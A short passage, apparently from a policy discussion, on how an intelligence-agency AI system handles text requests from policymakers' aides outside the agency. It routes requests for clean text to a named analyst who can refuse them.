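The directive also covers only the intelligence agencies' own personnel. If a policymaker's aide uses the system directly, no analyst has reviewed the text, and the aide may have no duty to answer for it. The system should therefore never make a logged release on its own to a requester outside the agency. It should give that requester the version with the shorter label and send any request for clean text to a named analyst who can refuse it.
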